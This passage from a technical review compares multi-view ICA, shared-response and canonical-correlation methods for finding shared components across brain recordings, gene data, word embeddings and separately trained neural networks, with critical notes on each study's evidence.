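| *Raiders* | 0.107 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.144 | 0.158 |
| *Sherlock* | 0.067 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.161 | 0.174 |

Learning the noise variances raised R² by only 0.007 to 0.014 over MultiView ICA, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two methods overlap on every data set. MultiView ICA's joint fit beat PermICA's post-hoc matching by over 0.09 on two data sets, by 0.037 on *Raiders* and by 0.015 on the clips. So most of the improvement over post-hoc matching seems to come from fitting the views together. Even the best score is only 0.2, in regions that Richard and colleagues chose because ConcatICA could predict them.

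The prediction test checks for a shared subspace, not for shared individual features. If MultiView ICA's fitted sources are mixed with the same invertible matrix Q in every view, the unmixing matrices become QWⁱ and the mixing matrices become AⁱQ⁻¹. The prediction multiplies one by the other, so Q cancels and R² stays the same. AVICA's source-specific weights prevent an exact cancellation. SRM's model leaves the directions of the shared signals undetermined, yet SRM predicted the *Sherlock* data slightly better than MultiView ICA did.

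On fMRI data, PermICA starts from views that SRM has already reduced and aligned, yet it predicted worse than SRM alone on three of the four data sets. Running ICA on each view separately and matching the results apparently undid part of the alignment.

Another test is to take nine consecutive images from the average sources of everyone but one person, and find the same moment in that person's sources. With 20 sources, MultiView ICA succeeded 87% of the time on *Sherlock* and 45% on *Forrest Gump*, compared with 61% and 19% for CanICA, the next best method on both. Its lead on the other two data sets was 3 percentage points or less. In the Shared ICA paper, Richard and colleagues found that ShICA-ML and MultiView ICA were almost equally accurate on this task, so learning the noise didn't help.

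In one experiment, eleven people watched some scenes of *Raiders* twice, and Richard and colleagues tried to locate the repeated scenes using one source at a time. MultiView ICA's three best sources did this more accurately than the three best from any other method. One of them mapped onto the brain's language network and another onto a visual pathway. This is encouraging, although the researchers fitted the model to both viewings and compared only the three best of 20 sources.

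### Repeated stimuli and measured noise

The largest test of AVICA used MEG recordings of 496 people from Cam-CAN, a study of adults of all ages in the Cambridge area. Each person repeatedly received three audio-visual stimuli. Richard and colleagues split the trials in half and averaged each half, which gave two versions of the response to each stimulus. They then reduced each person's data from 102 sensors to ten components and extracted ten shared sources.

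A stable method should return similar sources for both versions. AVICA's sources were closer together than those of MultiView ICA (p = 0.0005), PermICA (p = 0.0006) and ConcatICA (p = 2 × 10⁻⁹). These p-values are probably too small, because the 300 distances per method come from ten sources, three stimuli and ten runs on the same data, so they aren't independent. AVICA's shrinkage would also shorten the distances unless the sources were rescaled first.

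A separate experiment used fMRI recordings of people at rest. No stimulus aligned the recordings in time, so the rows of the data were brain locations instead of moments. Richard and colleagues split the participants into two groups of 100, ran each method on both groups and matched the resulting sources. AVICA and MultiView ICA gave more similar sources across the groups than the other methods did, and AVICA was the most stable with ten sources. The same design would suit neural networks. One could fit AVICA to two separate groups of networks and check whether the same sources appear in both.

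Richard and colleagues also used the Cam-CAN recordings to check the noise estimates. They measured each person's brain activity when no stimulus was present and compared it with AVICA's estimate of that person's total noise. On a logarithmic scale, the two had an r² of 0.50. Some of this relationship could reflect signal strength, because if one person's sensors recorded everything at twice the amplitude, the variance of both the baseline activity and the estimated noise would quadruple.

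A source can be shared by many people and still be uninteresting. Richard and colleagues applied MultiView ICA to data from 200 Cam-CAN participants and judged 9 of the 20 shared sources to be noise on visual inspection. The other 11 showed a clear sequence of responses, including activity in early auditory and visual areas.

### Shared ICA and differences in noise

Shared ICA (ShICA) can identify even Gaussian sources from three or more views, provided that no two of these sources have the same noise variance in every view. This condition is both necessary and sufficient. The views can be equally noisy. For example, three similar networks would meet the condition if one source had a noise variance of 0.5 in all three networks and another had a variance of 2 in all three.

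Richard and colleagues turn this result into a fast algorithm, ShICA-J. It begins with multiset CCA, an extension of CCA to more than two views, which gives each source an eigenvalue. For a source with noise variance v in all m views, the eigenvalue is (m + v)/(1 + v). The two sources in the three-network example have different eigenvalues, 2.33 and 1.67, so multiset CCA can separate them.

Multiset CCA can't separate sources with equal eigenvalues, even when the model is identifiable. Two sources have equal eigenvalues if, for example, both have noise variances of 0.5, 1 and 4 across three views, but in different orders. When eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small sampling error can mix the two sources completely. The subspace that the sources span is much more stable, so ShICA-J keeps it and searches within it for axes along which the signals are uncorrelated in every view at once. It then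 estimates the scale of each source.

In simulations with five views of four Gaussian sources that differed in their noise, ShICA-J and ShICA-ML needed far fewer samples than multiset CCA. ShICA-J failed when the sources were non-Gaussian and had equal noise, because it uses only covariances. ShICA-ML handled both cases but required more computation. On the fMRI prediction test, ShICA-J scored between 0.110 and 0.171, close to MultiView ICA, and was much faster. Using only covariances could be useful for neural networks, since the size of a covariance matrix doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

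### ShIndICA and private sources

MultiView ICA, AVICA and ShICA all assume that every source is present in every view. At best, they can approximate a private source as a shared one that is extremely noisy everywhere else. Pandeva and Forré (2022), in *Multi-View Independent Component Analysis with Shared and Individual Sources*, model private sources explicitly. Their method, ShIndICA, assumes

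xⁱ = Bⁱs + Cⁱpⁱ + Aⁱnⁱ

where s contains the shared sources, pⁱ contains view i's private sources, and Bⁱ and Cⁱ are the corresponding columns of the mixing matrix Aⁱ. All sources must be non-Gaussian and independent of each other, including private sources in different views. The theory allows views with more measurements than sources, provided the columns of each mixing matrix are linearly independent.

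With two or more views, the data then determine how many sources are shared, the mixing matrices up to order and sign, and the distributions of the sources and noise. The remaining noise leaves the exact value of each source on each row uncertain. ShIndICA also lacks AVICA's noise weights, and its fitting procedure treats all views and sources as equally noisy.

To choose the number of shared sources, Pandeva and Forré fit the model with different candidate numbers and measure how much the views disagree on new rows, averaged over the supposedly shared sources. The error rises if the number is too high, because the model then has to pair private sources with each other, but stays about the same if the number is too low. They therefore pick the largest number that gives the lowest error.

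In a simulation with two noiseless views of 100 sources each, ShIndICA recovered the mixing matrices almost perfectly once about half the sources were shared. MultiView ICA, ShICA and separate ICA with matching all did poorly in this setting. When every source was shared, ShIndICA did as well as MultiView ICA.

Another of their simulations is less favorable to learning the noise variances. It had ten views, no private sources, and noise variances between 1 and 2 that differed by view. ShIndICA and MultiView ICA estimated the mixing matrices best, and the baselines for this type of data included ShICA-ML. Weighting could help only a little here because, with many views, ideal weights would reduce the error variance of the average by only about 4%.

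Pandeva and Forré also applied ShIndICA to gene-expression data from two laboratories on the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*. Each data set had about 4,000 genes as rows and covered more than 250 experiments. The error on held-out genes was lowest with four shared sources. In one source, the most extreme genes were almost all remnants of viral DNA, and in the other three they largely matched groups of genes with known regulators.

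They then used the estimated sources to predict which genes share a regulator and checked the predictions against a public database. ShIndICA, with 5 of its 180 sources per laboratory set as shared, did only slightly better than ordinary ICA with none. Partial least squares, a method based on correlations between the data sets, did better than both on the highest-ranked predictions but fell behind after about the first 5,000. Pandeva and Forré suggest that ShIndICA and ordinary ICA may have found similar sources because so few were shared. In the version published in 2023, they used three laboratories and fewer sources. ShIndICA then beat ordinary ICA in all ten selected models, but they didn't include partial least squares in this comparison.

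### Work from 2025 and 2026

The more recent *MVICAD2* relaxes another assumption by letting the timing of a source differ between people. Among 597 Cam-CAN participants, its estimates of stretching in auditory responses and delay in visual responses correlated with age, in line with earlier research. AVICA would treat these systematic differences as random noise. However, *MVICAD2* fixes all noise variances at 1, and its advantage in simulations disappeared when there was a lot of noise or too many sources.

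The nonlinear model in *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* includes both shared and private signals, but its guarantee covers only the shared subspace. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) identifies two gaps in the theory. No known guarantee or algorithm covers shared factors that can be recovered only by combining views, and no guarantee covers private factors that are independent of each other only once the shared factors are known.

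### From brains to networks

Sample size is less of a problem for neural networks. The *Sherlock* data set has about 100 images per source when the model has 20 sources. GPT-2 small would allow 768 sources, and matching that ratio would require only about 76,000 tokens. The effective sample is smaller in both cases because successive brain images resemble each other, as do tokens from the same text.

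The increase in the number of sources is larger. The brain studies used between 5 and 50, and the two-laboratory gene test used 180 per data set. These results don't establish that a fit with 768 sources would be reliable or finish in a reasonable time.

The use of common stimuli carries over well from brain recordings to neural networks, because researchers can give several networks exactly the same inputs, without lapses of attention or differences in timing. Language models that split text into different tokens are an exception, because the rows of their data don't line up.

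The physical noise in brain recordings has no equivalent in neural networks. A network has no resting activity to check the noise estimates against, and because its response to a given input doesn't vary, researchers would have to use new inputs instead of repeated trials. They could still predict a left-out view by fitting the model to several networks on one set of texts, then using all but one of the networks to predict the last one's activations on new texts. To check the individual directions too, they could repeat the fit on a separate group of networks.

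## Case 2: linear shared spaces across separately trained networks

Group ICA can find the same source in several networks only if linear maps can align the networks' activations in a shared space. Researchers can check this without ICA by fitting the maps on some inputs and testing them on others. The maps often fit the held-out inputs well, especially in the last layers, but a good fit doesn't show which directions in the shared space are individual features.

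### The shared response model

In an early test, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, borrowed SRM from brain imaging. For networks i = 1, …, m, SRM minimizes the following error, summed over all inputs:

Σᵢ ‖xⁱ − Uⁱs‖², subject to (Uⁱ)ᵀUⁱ = I

Here xⁱ is network i's activation vector, s holds k shared signals, and the k columns of Uⁱ are orthonormal. If k equals the width of the layer, Uⁱ can only rotate or reflect s. A perfect fit then requires the distance between any two inputs' activation vectors to be the same in every network.

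Lu and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks and ten larger ResNet18 networks on each of two image datasets, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. They fitted SRM separately to each group of ten, using activations on images held out from training, and tested it on other images.

To measure the alignment, they correlated each network's activations for every pair of images. They repeated this across networks, taking the first image's activations from one network and the second image's from another. If all the networks used the same axes, the two sets of correlations would be identical. Before alignment, the correlations across networks showed no meaningful structure. After alignment, they resembled the correlations within networks, and the resemblance grew during training.

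In the last layer of the small networks, SRM explained 91% of the variance on CIFAR10 and 89% on CIFAR100. With ten unrelated networks, it would explain about 10% at most, because s is the average of the ten aligned networks and so contains a tenth of each. The fit was worse in early layers and in ResNet18.

Lu and colleagues suggest that networks end up rotated relative to each other because the final classifier works equally well after any rotation. But a linear classifier can also compensate for stretching, so this doesn't explain why rotations in particular fit well. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) give a more precise account in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. They assume that retraining a network always leads to the same outputs, and that the layers after the one of interest barely stretch or shrink distances. They prove that the layer's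 activations then agree across training runs up to a rotation, reflection or shift, plus an error that grows with this distortion.

The toy networks A and B show how a rotation can fail. The directions for s₁ and s₂ are 27° apart in A but 153° apart in B, and a rotation cannot change the angle between them. Even with rescaling, the best rotation of A explains only 20% of B's variance, while an unrestricted linear map explains all of it.

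### Canonical correlation and its many-view forms

Several alignment methods minimize the same quantity, averaged over inputs:

Σᵢ ‖Tⁱxⁱ − s‖²

The matrix Tⁱ maps network i into the shared space. Without a constraint, setting every map and every shared signal to zero would give a perfect score, so each method adds one:

- Generalized Procrustes analysis (GPA) allows only rotations and reflections, sometimes with one overall scale per network. Networks of different widths first need reducing to k dimensions. Without the scale, and with k equal to the width, GPA is the same as SRM.
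- Generalized canonical correlation analysis (GCCA) allows any linear maps but requires the shared signals to be uncorrelated and have variance one. With two networks, it finds the same directions as ordinary CCA.

The link to correlation is easiest to see with two networks and one shared signal. Let y¹ and y² be the networks' readings of the signal, each with variance one, and let ρ be their correlation. The best s is their average, which leaves a mean squared disagreement of 1 − ρ, so minimizing the disagreement maximizes the correlation. One form of multiset CCA extends this to many networks by maximizing the sum of the correlations over all pairs, without an explicit s.

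*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) describes how to compute CCA by whitening both networks' activations, calculating the covariances between the two whitened sets and applying a singular value decomposition to the result. The singular values are the canonical correlations. *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* (2024) notes that CCA on data that are already white is equivalent to finding the best rotation. For the toy networks, both canonical correlations are exactly 1, because whitening removes the difference in angles that prevented a rotation from matching them.

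Whitening also gives equal influence to a direction that carries a thousandth of the variance and one that carries half. To correct for this, Morcos and colleagues weight each canonical correlation by how much of the original activations its direction accounts for. They compared groups of five networks trained on CIFAR10 from different starting weights. In later layers, networks trained on the true labels were more alike than networks that had memorized randomly assigned labels. The memorizing networks were no more similar to each other than to the networks trained on true labels, so even identical training data don't guarantee a common space.

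CCA can also match one neuron to a combination of several. *Harmony in Diversity* (Horoi, Orozco Camacho et al., 2024) used CCA to align networks trained from different starting weights before averaging their parameters. The merged networks performed better than those from earlier methods, most of which paired neurons one to one.

### Agreement as a way to select features

A direction that two networks share may be more useful than one that merely has a large variance. Lewis, Gregor and Santos-Villalobos (2026) tested this idea on pretrained vision transformers in *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis*. They used CCA to find the directions each network shares with a partner network, projected its activations onto those directions, and trained a linear classifier on the projections.

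Applying CCA with a smaller network halved one network's 768 dimensions and raised its ImageNet accuracy from 68.6% to 73.1%, while reducing it to the same size with PCA gave 68.4%. CCA lowered accuracy in other cases. Cutting the largest network from 1,024 dimensions to 192 lowered its accuracy from 79.6% to 76.3%. On Caltech-101, a data set with very uneven class sizes, one network's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 55.2%.

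Lewis and colleagues also report large gains without reducing the dimension, which they attribute to structure passing from the larger network to the smaller one. The smallest network improved from 34.2% to 44.7% or 44.8%, depending on which of three larger networks it was paired with. Whitening is a more likely explanation. When the dimension stays the same, the partner affects only the rotation applied after whitening, and a linear classifier trained by gradient descent is essentially unaffected by rotations of its inputs. This would explain why the choice of partner hardly mattered. Whitening may also account for part of CCA's advantage over PCA in the reduced spaces.

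### Rotations compared with freer maps

Three other studies from 2026 tested whether a network's aligned activations for an input could pick out the same input in another network.

*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) aligned four transformers and Mamba, a language model with a different architecture, using the average activations for short texts. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues, 2026) used a separate language model for each of ten languages and searched for translations of the same sentence. *MOSAIC* (Chanda and Madiraju, 2026) aligned models trained on microscope images of tissue, fitting 64 shared dimensions and searching for the matching image patch among 5,000 candidates.

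| Study and test | Rotations (GPA) | Freer linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| Gabriel and colleagues, final layer | 0.91–0.93 | 0.82–0.85 (pairwise regression) |
| Gabriel and colleagues, middle layers | 0.26–0.40 | 0.56–0.67 (pairwise regression) |
| Achara and colleagues, ten languages | 0.433 | 0.487 (GCCA) |
| Chanda and Madiraju, tissue images | 0.604 | 0.997 (GCCA) |

Each score is the share of searches that ranked the correct match first. Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows, because Gabriel and colleagues searched among only 32 texts.

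GPA probably led in the final layer partly because the sample was small. Each regression fitted up to about four million coefficients to only 128 training texts, whereas a rotation in GPA's 100 dimensions has 4,950 free angles. In the middle layers of the transformers, two directions carried at least 98% of the variance, an imbalance that a rotation can't change. When Gabriel and colleagues fitted the final-layer space to ordinary prose and tested it on mathematical expressions, they found the right match among ten only 30% of the time.

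GCCA's large advantage on tissue images comes partly from having more dimensions to work with, not just from its freer maps. Chanda and Madiraju used PCA to reduce each model to 64 dimensions before applying GPA, while GCCA could search all the original dimensions for directions that the models shared. AVICA's usual PCA step could also discard shared directions. GPA preserved each model's structure better, keeping 74% of each patch's nearest neighbors on average.

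Finding the right patch is also much easier than reproducing a model's activations. Chanda and Madiraju translated activations from one model to another through a 64-dimensional shared space. The translations explained 39% of the target's variance, compared with 56% when they mapped a model's activations into the space and back to the same model. Retrieval can therefore be near-perfect even when the models differ greatly.

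The results on whether a joint fit helps are mixed. With ten languages, GPA scored 0.433 and separate rotations for each pair scored 0.430. But when Achara and colleagues added more models to the joint alignment of two poorly matched image models, the match between the original two steadily improved. Similarly, a clean view can help AVICA unmix a noisy one.

### A rotation that the fit cannot detect

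None of these scores shows that the axes of the shared space are features, for the same reason as in the brain prediction test. In SRM, take any k × k orthogonal matrix Q, replace every Uⁱ with UⁱQ, and replace s with Qᵀs. The constraint still holds:

(UⁱQ)ᵀ(UⁱQ) = Qᵀ(Uⁱ)ᵀUⁱQ = QᵀQ = I

The predicted activations don't change either:

(UⁱQ)(Qᵀs) = Uⁱs

Every choice of Q therefore gives the same error on every input, including new ones. With 64 shared signals, this leaves 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 angles undetermined. Adding networks or inputs doesn't help, because Q cancels in each network separately. Retrieval scores don't help either, since Q rotates all the networks' points together and preserves the distances and angles between them.

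Rotating the shared signals and every map by the same Q also leaves the total error in GCCA unchanged. Standard algorithms still choose axes by ordering them from most to least agreement across networks. As with multiset CCA, this fails when axes tie. In the toy example, (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 correlate perfectly across the two networks, just as s₁ and s₂ do.

### Neurons, ICA and the choice of axes

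The neurons could provide the missing axes if they corresponded across networks. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) argues that they don't, based on nine copies of the language model Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than a constant would. After a single rotation of those activations, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of their variance, within 2.5 percentage points of its score on the original copy. This is good evidence for a shared space.

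McCann also concludes that the rotations are uniformly random, but the evidence for this is weaker. One test measures how far each rotation is from leaving the activations unchanged, and the other examines its eigenvalues. A random reordering of the neurons would give almost the same results on both tests, even though every neuron would still have an exact counterpart.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested the neurons more directly. They compared Pythia-160M with other language models on 627 sentences, matching each neuron in one model to its most correlated neuron in the other and measuring the correlation on held-out sentences. The average was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 when they randomly rotated one model's axes. The difference was small but had the same sign in all 12 pairs. Two copies of Pythia-160M with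 different seeds reached only 0.30, far from the near-perfect correlations that a mere reordering would produce. So the axes of the neurons are not completely arbitrary, but they are a poor guide to shared features.

Neurons may still correspond under some conditions. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if two networks match at two adjacent layers, apart from a linear map and a shift, and the task is hard enough, their individual neurons must also match, apart from scale. The rotation argument doesn't rule this out, because it uses the activations of only one layer.

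ICA can instead choose the axes along which the shared signals are least Gaussian. In the toy example, it would recover s₁ and s₂, because mixtures of the two are equally well aligned but closer to Gaussian.

Nelson and colleagues prove a similar result for ICA run on each network separately. If retrained networks agree up to a linear map and a small error, whitening followed by ICA yields components that agree up to order and sign, again with a small error. In their experiments, ICA also resolved much of the remaining ambiguity between pretrained models.

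Axes that are consistent across networks still may not match the factors that generated the data. Nelson and colleagues distinguish agreement between training runs from recovery of those factors, which requires further assumptions. If the factors depend on each other, ICA could find the same mixtures of them in every network.

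## Case 3: ICA axes that recur across word embeddings

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. Embeddings of different languages are a little like separately trained networks, because they encode many of the same distinctions along different directions. Researchers have used them to test whether ICA finds the same axes when run on each embedding separately.

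*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) compared the ICA axes of embeddings from seven languages, then from a language model and five image models. Many axes recurred. A later study of three of the languages found that only a minority of axes were both reproducible within a language and detectable in the others.

### Seven languages, fitted separately

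The seven languages were English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. For each one, Yamagiwa and colleagues took 50,000 words from fastText, a public collection of 300-dimensional embeddings trained on each language's own text. They then did the following:

1. Center and whiten each language's vectors with PCA.
2. Run FastICA, a standard ICA algorithm, on each language alone, which gives 300 axes per language.
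3. Flip axes where necessary so that the longer tail of each is positive.
4. Link words across languages with a dictionary. English and Spanish had 11,965 translation pairs, covering 4,991 English words.
5. Correlate every English axis with every axis of the other language over these pairs. Match the two axes with the highest correlation, then the next two, and so on.

Matched English and Spanish ICA axes have clearly positive correlations, while most unmatched pairs have correlations close to zero. Matching PCA axes in the same way gave lower correlations between matched axes, and many unmatched axes were correlated too. PCA orders directions by variance, so where variances are nearly equal, small differences between two data sets can rotate the axes.

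The main plot makes both methods look better than they would across all 300 axes, because it shows only the 100 best-aligned ones. Using the same word pairs for matching and scoring is less of a concern, because with about 5,000 words, the best of 300 unrelated axes would typically reach a correlation of only about 0.04 by chance.

The ICA axes were also easier to interpret. On a separate English embedding, Yamagiwa and colleagues took the top five words of each axis and added an unrelated "intruder" word. On average, the intruder was 1.57 times as far from the top words as the top words were from each other, compared with 1.13 times for PCA axes.

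### The ships-and-sea axis

One of the five best-aligned axes concerns ships and the sea. Yamagiwa and colleagues took the English words with the highest values on it and found that their translations had high values on the matched axis in all six other languages.

This check runs in one direction, from English outwards, so it doesn't show which words score highest on the Japanese or Chinese axis. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, labeled the axes of each language by its own top words. Their group of matched axes on this theme had these labels:

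- English: boat, sail, buoy
- Japanese: fishing industry, fisherman, whaling
- Chinese: fisherman, sampan, whaling

The English axis is mostly about boats, and the other two are mostly about fishing. The three are clearly related, but calling them the same feature would overstate their similarity.

### A language model and five image models

Yamagiwa and colleagues also compared the English fastText axes with BERT, a transformer whose vector for each token depends on the surrounding sentence. They ran ICA on the 768-dimensional BERT vectors of 100,000 tokens and matched 300 of the axes to fastText's 300. The ships-and-sea axis appeared in BERT too. Two uses of "shore" meaning the edge of the sea had large values on this axis, while "shore" in "shore up" had a value close to zero.

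So the BERT axis responds to meaning in context, but the matching can't account for this. FastText gives "shore" the same value in every sentence, so variation between uses of the word can only lower the correlation. If half of a BERT axis's variance came from differences between uses of the same word, its correlation with a fastText axis could not exceed √0.5, or about 0.71. An axis that depended entirely on context would have no fastText counterpart, and 468 of the 768 BERT axes went unmatched.

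The image comparison is closer to the problem of matching networks, because every model received the same 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 100 from each of 1,000 classes. The second-to-last layers of the five models had between 368 and 768 dimensions. Yamagiwa and colleagues matched the axes of four of the models to those of a vision transformer, ViT-Base, and found that ResMLP-12 aligned particularly well. One ViT-Base axis responded to bottles and beers, and so did the axes matched to it in three of the other models. The researchers also used the ImageNet class names to link this ViT-Base axis to a fastText axis with "beer", "bottle" and "wine".

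The procedure matched 276 of ViT-Base's ICA axes to an axis in each of the other four models. With PCA, it matched 292. The number of matches is a poor measure of their quality because greedy matching continues until one side runs out of axes, however weak the remaining correlations are.

### Translating with matched axes

Yamagiwa and colleagues used translation to test their axis matching on new words. They matched axes using about 5,000 English words, then took 1,500 others and looked for each one's nearest vector in the target language. They compared this method with two maps fitted directly to the translation pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct translations, averaged over Spanish, French, German, Italian and Russian. For the last column, they first distorted each language's embedding with a random linear transformation.

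| Method | Original embeddings | After random distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted linear map | 84.7 | 55.3 |
| Rotation | 85.0 | 18.7 |
| ICA with matched axes | 19.5 | 18.6 |
| PCA with matched axes | 0.9 | 0.6 |

ICA's result hardly changes under the distortion because whitening removes any invertible linear transformation. At 19.5%, it is far above the chance rate of about 1 in 50,000. Yamagiwa and colleagues call ICA comparable to the supervised methods, but on these embeddings it is comparable only to the rotation after the distortion.

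In the original embeddings, the languages share much more than the matched axes capture. If one English axis corresponds to a combination of two Spanish axes, a linear map can use both, but one-to-one matching can use only one. Whitening may also hurt ICA by giving low-variance directions as much influence as high-variance ones.

On a second set of embeddings, MUSE, ICA reached 43.3%. Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest that this is because the MUSE embeddings are already aligned across languages. Their distortion test points to another cause, since ICA still scored 43.3% after the random transformations destroyed that alignment.

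### Repeated runs and a significance test

ICA always returns as many components as the user requests, and *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) notes that some of them may contain only noise. Results also vary between runs, so a single run per language can't show which axes are reliable.

Li, Matsuda and Yanaka checked this for English, Japanese and Chinese, using the same fastText collection. For each language, they ran ICA ten times and grouped the resulting 3,000 components into 300 clusters by absolute correlation. Each cluster's quality score is the average similarity among its members minus their average similarity to all other components. A score near 1 means that the component recurred almost unchanged across runs.

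The scores dropped sharply below 0.8. Only 118 English, 64 Japanese and 104 Chinese clusters scored above that value, so most of the 300 axes in each language were not reliably reproducible.

To compare languages, Li, Matsuda and Yanaka used a test developed for brain recordings. For every pair of components from two different languages, the test checks whether their values on words with the same meaning could be independent, correcting for the large number of pairs. They used the 118 best components from each language, even though 54 of the Japanese and 14 of the Chinese components scored below 0.8. The test linked 120 of the 354 components into 47 groups, of which 26 included all three languages and 21 included two.

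The 26 groups amount to 9% of the original 300 axes. The components in a group may match only loosely, because a correlation of 0.147 was enough to establish a group and 0.111 was enough to join one. Two components with a correlation of 0.147 share about 2% of their variance. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that components are related, but much weaker evidence that they represent the same feature.

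Five people who knew all three languages also judged whether the matched axes had similar meanings. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.364 and conclude that the axes agree fairly well with human judgment. But kappa measures how much the judges agreed with each other, not how often they accepted a match. The chance agreement used in the calculation, 0.531, implies that the judges said "similar" either about 62% or about 38% of the time.

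Reproducible axes may also be statistically dependent. In *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) calculated the average of sᵢ²sⱼ² for pairs of ICA components in an English embedding. With unit variances, this average is 1 if the components are independent. It was 1.93 for axes about dishes and beer. It was 2.00 for axes about Greece and gods, because names such as Demeter and Hera have large values on both. If every language has the same dependence, ICA could still find similar axes in all of them, even though its assumption of independence is false.

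### What a joint fit could add

Both studies fit each language separately and then match the axes, much as PermICA does before its final averaging. The Spanish fit doesn't use English, and the dictionary is used only after the axes are fixed. The languages share no likelihood, so the fit doesn't favor axes on which they agree. Neither study uses noise weights.

Suppose the Hindi embedding is less reliable than the English and Spanish ones, with a noise variance of 4 for the ships-and-sea source, compared with 0.25 in both English and Spanish. Noise weights would keep Hindi from degrading the average, but leaving Hindi out would do almost as well, since the error variance would be 0.121 with Hindi and 0.125 without it. The larger benefit would probably be to the Hindi embedding, because AVICA could search for the Hindi direction that best follows a source already well estimated from English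 and Spanish.

A joint fit would also have less data, because AVICA could use only words with translations in all six other languages. At most 4,821 of the English words used for matching have these translations. With 300 sources, that gives about 16 words per source, compared with 167 when each language can use all 50,000 of its words.

Translation errors also violate AVICA's assumption that the noise on different sources is independent, because one wrong translation can give a misleading reading on many sources at once. AVICA would also treat real differences in meaning, such as the emphasis in Japanese on fishing, as noise. It assumes a source distribution with an excess kurtosis of 0.75, but the median for the ICA axes ranges from 12 in Chinese to 30 in English, so their tails are far heavier.

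### From word vectors to activations

A fastText table has one row per word, whereas a table of language-model activations has one row per token, and the same word gives different rows depending on its position and the text before it. Some axes found in activations may therefore have no equivalent in a word embedding. For example, *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) ran ICA on the image tokens inside a vision-language model and found axes for positions in the image as well as for objects.

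Fitting ICA is harder too. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka tried ICA on BERT, but it did not converge, which they blame mainly on a shortage of parallel text. More data doesn't always solve this. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) used a million tokens from GPT-2 small, and standard FastICA converged on only 2 of 12 layers. Scaling every activation vector to length one raised this to 8, and accepting fits in which 95% of the components had settled raised it to 10. However, the scaling can spoil an exact linear match between two networks, because it divides corresponding vectors by different amounts unless the networks differ only by a rotation and an overall scale.

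Liu and Han also measured how much text each component needs by cutting away the preceding context and recording the shortest passage, up to 11 tokens, that still activated the component strongly. Most components in early layers needed only the token itself or a few tokens, and word embeddings could share components of this kind. Later layers had more components that depended on longer context, and these tended to have lower kurtosis. ICA may therefore be least reliable for the components that distinguish contextual models from word embeddings, though AVICA might still separate them if their noise differs between networks.

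Repeated ICA runs on sentence embeddings have found one strong signal fairly consistently. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, fitted 32 components to English sentences and their translations, then looked for the component that differed most between the two languages. They repeated this eight times for each of four models and ten languages. Two models gave a consistent component for all ten languages, and the other two did so for nine and seven. In preliminary tests, fits with many more components either gave no clear signal or did not converge. The researchers analyzed each model separately, so the result doesn't show that different models share the component.

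Nelson and colleagues did compare separately trained language models. They took two copies of Pythia-160M with different network seeds, ran FastICA on the layer before the output of each, and matched the components with the Hungarian algorithm. They measured the remaining distance between the two sets of activations, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two points:

- Matching neurons one to one: 0.219
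- Separate ICA with matched components: 0.202
- Best rotation, fitted to both networks: 0.150
- Best linear map, fitted to both networks: 0.131

ICA achieved a quarter of the rotation's improvement. It did better on image models, with 40% for a pair of ResNet-18 classifiers and 38% and 59% for two pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in missing parts of an image. All these figures come from the data used for the fits.

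They also describe whole activation vectors, so a few well-matched components could be hidden among many poorly matched ones. The held-out test that de Varda and colleagues used for neurons would show whether such components exist if someone applied it to ICA components.

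## Case 4: group ICA applied to language-model neurons

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted MultiView ICA, AVICA or Shared ICA to the activations of several neural networks, with or without SAEs for comparison. The closest studies each cover only part of this. Nelson and colleagues matched ICA components between separately trained networks, but fitted each network separately and didn't use SAEs. Liu and Han compared ICA with SAEs inside one model at a time. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of aligning features across models, all based on SAEs. It also works out the purely linear case, in which requiring two models' features to agree leads to CCA, which resembles a step in CanICA.

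Researchers have applied CanICA to language models, but they used different texts given to one model as the views and matched components across models afterwards.

### Components made of neurons

In most of the earlier cases, each row of the data was an input and each source had one value per input. CanICA reverses these roles, so each row is a neuron, each column is a token, and each component has one value per neuron. Neuroscientists call this spatial ICA because their rows are places in the brain, and they call each component a functional network.

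Using neurons as rows limits which tables can form a group. Running one model on ten texts produces ten tables with the same rows, so CanICA can combine them. Tables from two separately trained models have no rows in common, because the models' neurons don't correspond by position.

In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) first looked for functional networks within single models. They recorded the outputs of the MLP blocks in GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B on news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code. For each model, they fitted ten components jointly to many texts and used them as templates. They then ran ICA on other texts one at a time and counted the components whose neurons overlapped with those of a template.

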